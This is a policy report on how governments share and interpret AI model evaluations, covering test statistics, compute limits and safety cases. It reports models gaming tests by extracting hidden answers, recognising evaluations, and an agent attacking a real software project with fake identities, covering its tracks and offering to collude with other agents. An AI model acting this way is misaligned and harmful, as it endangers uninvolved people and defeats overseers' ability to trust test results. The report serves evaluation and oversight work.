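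The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Dividing the work also makes sense, because Singapore can run a test in Kiswahili but needs Kenyans to judge the answers. Still, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of an exercise, which would let more countries check the results themselves.

No joint exercise by the network after July 2025 was found, but Singapore and South Korea continued testing as a pair. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they used 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, to study how agents leak data when nobody is attacking them.

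### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use
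- check the results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each test separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- state the uncertainty and make the test resemble real conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

The eight points are sensible advice, but they set no minimum number of runs or tokens, so two institutes could follow all of them and still get very different results.

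The members also published five open questions. They had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, or on how flexible report templates should be. Three institutes have since written about the others, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

- **What should testers do first when money and time are short?** France's institute recommends asking which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a quick test.
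- **How much should they publish?** Canada's favours as much as possible, except for details such as jailbreak methods and test questions on weapons.
- **How should they test a whole product instead of the model inside it?** Singapore's suggests realistic test conditions and a mixture of automated and human marking.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first detailed guidance when they met in Seoul in July. Under the guidance, testers must score every model's answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompts if they want to find each model's best performance. Two teams could therefore both follow the guidance and report different scores if one worked harder to get the best performance from a model. Testers should record each change to the prompts so that readers can see why the scores differ.

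The guidance covers only automatically scored tests. It leaves out safeguard tests, propensity tests, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. Governments relied on these harder tests for some of their most important decisions in 2026. The American ban on Fable 5 followed a finding about its safeguards, and the British warning about Zero Energy followed a test of agents. The members plan to work on agents next.

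### Sharing findings without sharing tests

Governments without their own testers can learn from the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. UK AISI coordinated the interim edition, published in May 2024. The reviewers collect findings from institutes, companies and universities and point out where experts disagree. For example, a minister who has read the report's warning that models increasingly recognise tests can ask whether the model recognised the test when a company presents a reassuring result.

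The report is more useful for general lessons than for decisions about a particular model, because a broad review takes months to prepare and developers may release stronger models in the meantime.

Britain also works with individual countries. On 30 June 2026 it issued a joint statement with Germany on developing advanced AI safely and rigorously understanding and managing its risks. Germany belongs to the network only through the European Union, so the statement gives it a direct link to Britain. A May agreement with Australia covers best practice in testing and the sharing of research.

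The United Kingdom's cooperation with the United States has gone furthest. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. Joint testing means that neither government has to rely entirely on the other's account.

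### Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the day AISI's warning letter to him became public, Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office describes them as follows:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers share what they know and report incidents quickly.
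- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027 and will host its leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

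The standards will matter more than the guardrails, which are broad enough for almost any government to support. Most developers could claim that independent experts check their work. A standard could specify how much time those experts must have, which version of the model they get and who sees their report.

The G20 includes China and India, which are not in the network, but not Singapore, which helped lead all three joint exercises. The group also tends to agree on non-binding principles. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, traces this approach through 71 G20 documents, including the 2019 AI principles, and argues that the group has kept cooperating on AI through a pandemic and a war. This record makes a declaration in Manchester plausible, but it doesn't show that governments would accept duties to test models or share results.

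The United States is the main obstacle. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 could go ahead without him. It adopted a declaration covering AI in Johannesburg in 2025 although the American delegation stayed away, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But a compact without the United States would exclude the country where most leading developers are based.

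Trump objects more to worldwide rules than to cooperation. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. They could use it to warn each other about an escaped agent without letting each other test their models. The White House accord that American companies signed the same month also provides for outside auditors, much like Burnham's third guardrail. Burnham may therefore find it easier to get American support for particular checks than for a global agreement that requires them.

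### What accepting another country's results would take

Suppose Britain tests a model and Japan wants to use the result. Japan would need to know which version Britain tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many runs and tokens it used, and how it scored the results. These details are often missing. NIST warns that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

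The institutes could check their methods by running the same test on the same open-weight model, which wouldn't require a developer's permission, and publishing their scores together, much as chemistry laboratories compare results from identical samples. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the institutes could look for the cause before relying on each other's tests of unreleased models.

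Sharing unreleased models would be riskier. During one of UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, and has since tightened its security. A developer could reasonably refuse to give a dangerous model to ten institutes if AISI, the best-funded of them, had trouble containing it. Sharing test records would be safer, but they could still reveal attack methods or trade secrets.

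Governments also have to trust each other's motives. The 17-day dispute over British access to American models showed that even a close ally can lose access for political reasons. A government might exaggerate the faults of a rival's models or keep quiet about faults in its own companies' models. Joint tests reduce this risk because both governments would have to agree to hide a bad result.

Countries could accept each other's measurements and still decide for themselves how to respond. If tests showed that Heron could sometimes take over a small, unguarded network, Britain might warn its water companies while Singapore did nothing because its networks were better protected. Under European law, a British finding could prompt the European Commission to investigate Heron, but the Commission would have to do its own evaluation before ordering the developer to reduce a systemic risk.

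## How much a test result can prove

Governments can rely on one another's test results only if those results are sound. Even careful testers can get very different results from the same model, depending on how many times they run a test, how much computing time they allow and what they count as a success. In 2026, all three choices affected results that governments were using. One British test that year also targeted real people outside the laboratory.

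### How many runs it takes

A model that passes a test in three of ten runs could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. This range is the 95% confidence interval. A model with a success rate at the bottom of the range would pass three or more times in only 2.5% of such ten-run tests, and a model at the top would pass three times or fewer in only 2.5% of them.

If a model passes 12 runs out of 12, the range for its true success rate is 74% to 100%. A model with success rate *p* passes all 12 runs with probability *p*<sup>12</sup>, which is 2.5% when *p* is about 0.74.

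The British cyber results from 2026 support different claims:

| Result | 95% interval | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | The model can take over a small, undefended network | It would succeed about a third of the time |
| A newer version on the same range, 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Its successes are not rare flukes | It is better than the earlier version |
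| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | It usually succeeds on this network | It never fails, or would do as well on other networks |

Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. Testers would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

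Ministers didn't need that precision for their April warning to businesses. Even at a 7% success rate, a gang that tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts were independent. A real company might notice the early failures and block later attempts, but the model would still be dangerous enough to justify asking companies to update their software.

Failures are harder to interpret. A model that fails all ten runs of a test could still have a success rate of up to 31%, so a minister who hears that a new model failed a hacking test should ask how many runs the test included.

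More runs can make the estimate for Zero Energy more precise, and a government can easily afford them. Thirty more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $5,000 at the median price. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where a result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. But more runs on Zero Energy can't show whether the model would succeed against other companies. Testers need other networks for that, and the Zero Energy network took five months to build.

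### How much computing time the model gets

More computing time can raise a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and difficult academic questions, with token limits ten to a thousand times the usual level. When a model's record of its work grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts so that the model could continue. Each model could also submit up to 999 answers to each task. The researchers added earlier results from two of AISI's cyber tests.

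AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The gain was about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although the limit for the academic questions was 5 million. Performance on a set of medical questions stopped improving within the usual limit. According to AISI, the gains differ because extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written.

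In some of the experiments, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. This is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a stolen password works, but less so for medical advice, where nobody tells the model straight away whether its advice was correct.

The token limit affects both how capable a model looks and how fast AI seems to be improving. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks that take a human expert roughly two hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million, they could complete 14-hour tasks at the same success rate. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would cut a doubling time of five months to about three.

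AISI had used the lower limit for its estimate that the length of these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. The pace that ministers described in their April letter to businesses therefore depended partly on a testing choice that readers were unlikely to know about. The same choice can affect whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that could complete an eight-hour cyber task, the same model would be below the threshold when tested with 2.5 million tokens and above it with 50 million.

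A low limit was useful because it made results from different years comparable. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI also found that without the limit, the newest models succeeded too often to calculate how long a task they could manage. Until recently the limit also mattered less because, as AISI noted in March, older models often got stuck early and gained little from more time.

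AISI therefore tests at several limits and publishes a curve, which shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. Officials can read the part of the curve that matches the attacker they are worried about. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high limits show what a well-funded group could do, while results at low limits show what people with less money could do. Tests at high limits are expensive, so AISI is trying to predict their results from cheaper runs.

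### Whether cheating counts as success

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's "time horizon" varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it scored cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden checks tested.

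METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these ways of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

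METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but it gives a government less independent evidence than METR's involvement suggests. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

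Cheating isn't limited to one model or one tester. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Deciding what counts as cheating is especially difficult in a hacking test, because a good hacker looks for routes that nobody intended. A model that exploits a forgotten password on the target network has shown the skill the test is meant to measure, but one that reads the answer from the tester's files has shown a different skill, which may also be dangerous.

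The best remedy is to read the transcripts of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test. Reading them takes time, because an agent may work for hours and produce millions of tokens, so AISI has released software called Transect to help. If the testers still can't agree on how to score what they find, they can publish the result under every reasonable scoring rule, as METR did.

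### From a written plan to a working laboratory

The 2025 biology results appear to contradict each other. AISI's study found that AI increased non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus 4.7-fold, but in a randomised trial, novices with AI did slightly worse in a laboratory than novices without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

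The two studies measured different things. In AISI's study, people had to write a document, which language models are good at. In the trial, participants had to keep cells alive, measure tiny volumes of liquid and notice when something had gone wrong. Correct written instructions help with this work only if the person can follow them.

The trial's result was also less certain than the two percentages suggest, because they represent only 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from cutting a novice's odds of success by four-fifths to tripling them. The researchers would have needed about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

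The two findings can both be true if AI removes one obstacle, planning, but leaves several others. That is a reason to keep safeguards on virology questions and to check the remaining obstacles, such as the difficulty of buying the materials.

Repeating the trial with newer models and more people would give better evidence. The researchers should also include people with some laboratory training, since they may be the ones whose success depends on having a good plan. Such trials are slow and expensive, so governments will probably have to make most decisions about new models without one.

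### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or follow rules that it would otherwise break. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Tests are also difficult to disguise. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

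Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that to tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

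### When the test itself does harm

During a routine AISI cyber test in July 2026, AI agents targeted real people. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

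In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

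The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the agents had been active since 25 July, and AISI didn't notice until 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed the agents had violated its terms of service, and that OpenAI disclosed a similar accident the same day. During a test by the security firm Irregular, OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

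AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had all the information they needed.

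Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs weren't independent, because later agents were using what earlier ones had left on GitHub, so the usual confidence interval for that rate would be misleading. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

In October, AISI ran follow-up experiments to examine the cause more closely. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of what the model had done up to a certain point and let it continue. It then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the change did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. A model can therefore behave worse, as well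 as better, when it believes it is in a test.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack somebody when it starts an ordinary task.

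After the incident AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had made three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- Testers restrict internet access more tightly and must justify it for each evaluation.
- Monitoring software watches the runs as they happen and can flag or block actions outside the task.
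- Staff design tests on the assumption that a model may go beyond its instructions, and check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

The pause created a different risk, that a government's main testers may miss a dangerous new model while they repair their own systems. Tighter controls can also make a test less realistic, since a real attacker would have access to the whole internet. AISI can partly avoid this by simulating the outside world. In September it reported that, in simulations where no outsider could be harmed, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

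AISI says its purpose is to uncover this kind of behaviour. The accident produced evidence that a better-controlled test might have missed, but the maintainer who stopped the attack had not agreed to take part. AISI disclosed the incident and said it would ask METR for an independent review. The Australian government has since published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

### Whether rules should wait for better evidence

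The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when results are this uncertain. Officials who act on limited evidence may make rules that are ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come before they are ready.

Michael Schwarz, then Microsoft's chief economist, argued in 2023 that governments should not regulate AI until it was causing meaningful harm. Rishi Sunak took a milder view that year, saying it was too early to legislate. The biology trial gives both views some support. A government that had banned models from discussing virology because of the 4.7-fold result would have hindered vaccine researchers without knowing whether amateurs could use the plans. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models also shows how much disruption a disputed finding can cause.

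However, those who want to wait have to say what evidence would be enough and when it could be available. Participants in the biology trial used models from summer 2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. If every rule had to wait for a trial of the latest models, the trial would usually be out of date before the rule took effect.

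In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the broader criticism that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, though they don't object to evidence itself. AI companies also control much of the information that regulators would need, so a company could withhold that information and benefit from the lack of proof. The paper compares this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

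They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 regulatory goals, including independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules make sense even to somebody who doubts that AI is dangerous, because the information could show that the doubts are justified. California and the European Union now require some of this, while in Britain AISI can still only request it.

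The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks is thin and mixed. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels also proved correct, but people have warned about other technologies that turned out to be fairly safe. The comparison is more convincing as an argument about incentives, because a company that profits from delay has a reason to keep asking for more proof.

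Rules that produce evidence don't settle how to respond to an alarming result either. It helps to ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. If the April warning to businesses had been exaggerated, companies would have spent some money on security they needed anyway, so three successful runs were enough evidence to issue it. Mistakenly banning a widely used model would do much more harm, so a ban needs stronger evidence, or at least an early review date. Officials should be most willing to act on incomplete evidence when the harm from waiting couldn't be undone, such as when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's files for anyone to download.

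### Safety cases

A safety case brings separate test results together in one argument. As AISI defines it, the argument must show that an AI system is safe in a specific setting, during training or in use. The developer states a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to write safety cases. AISI began working on them for AI in August 2024, mainly for risks from models more advanced than those that existed then.

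Suppose the developer of the invented model Heron wants to show that its release won't help a moderately skilled gang take over small water companies. It could argue that Heron lacks the ability, and AISI published a template for this kind of argument about hacking in November 2024. But Heron has already taken over a simulated network twice, so that argument fails. The developer would have to argue that its safeguards will stop the gang, which AISI illustrated with an example in May 2025. It would need to support several smaller claims:

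1. The safeguards cover every way the gang could use Heron, including through other companies' products.
2. Skilled testers with as much time and money as the gang could not get past them.
3. If somebody finds a jailbreak later, the developer will notice and repair it before the gang can do much damage.
4. Nobody can steal the model's files and run it without safeguards.

In the invented case, testers found a jailbreak after two days. This contradicts the second claim, so a reviewer could see at once that the argument no longer holds. A reviewer given only a list of good benchmark scores would have missed the problem. A safety case also requires the developer to show that the model is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against the release. The European Code of Practice similarly requires developers to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

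A safety case is limited by the tests it relies on. A developer would need to see a model fail about 300 times in a row to claim with 95% confidence that its success rate on a cyber range is below 1%, and the claim would still apply only to that range and token limit. Even 300 failures might not be enough if the model might have recognised the test and hidden its ability. In their November letter to the prime minister, AISI's directors expressed similar doubts about testing much more capable systems. Until better tests exist, a developer writing an honest safety case for such a system might have to conclude that it can't show the system is safe.

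The people writing a safety case may also begin with the answer they want. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model that customers have used for months without an accident.

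One protection is to pay an independent team to use the same evidence to write a case that the model is dangerous. The developer could also state in advance which findings would invalidate its argument, such as a new jailbreak or a large improvement in the model's performance when testers raise the token limit, and agree to review the release if any appear.
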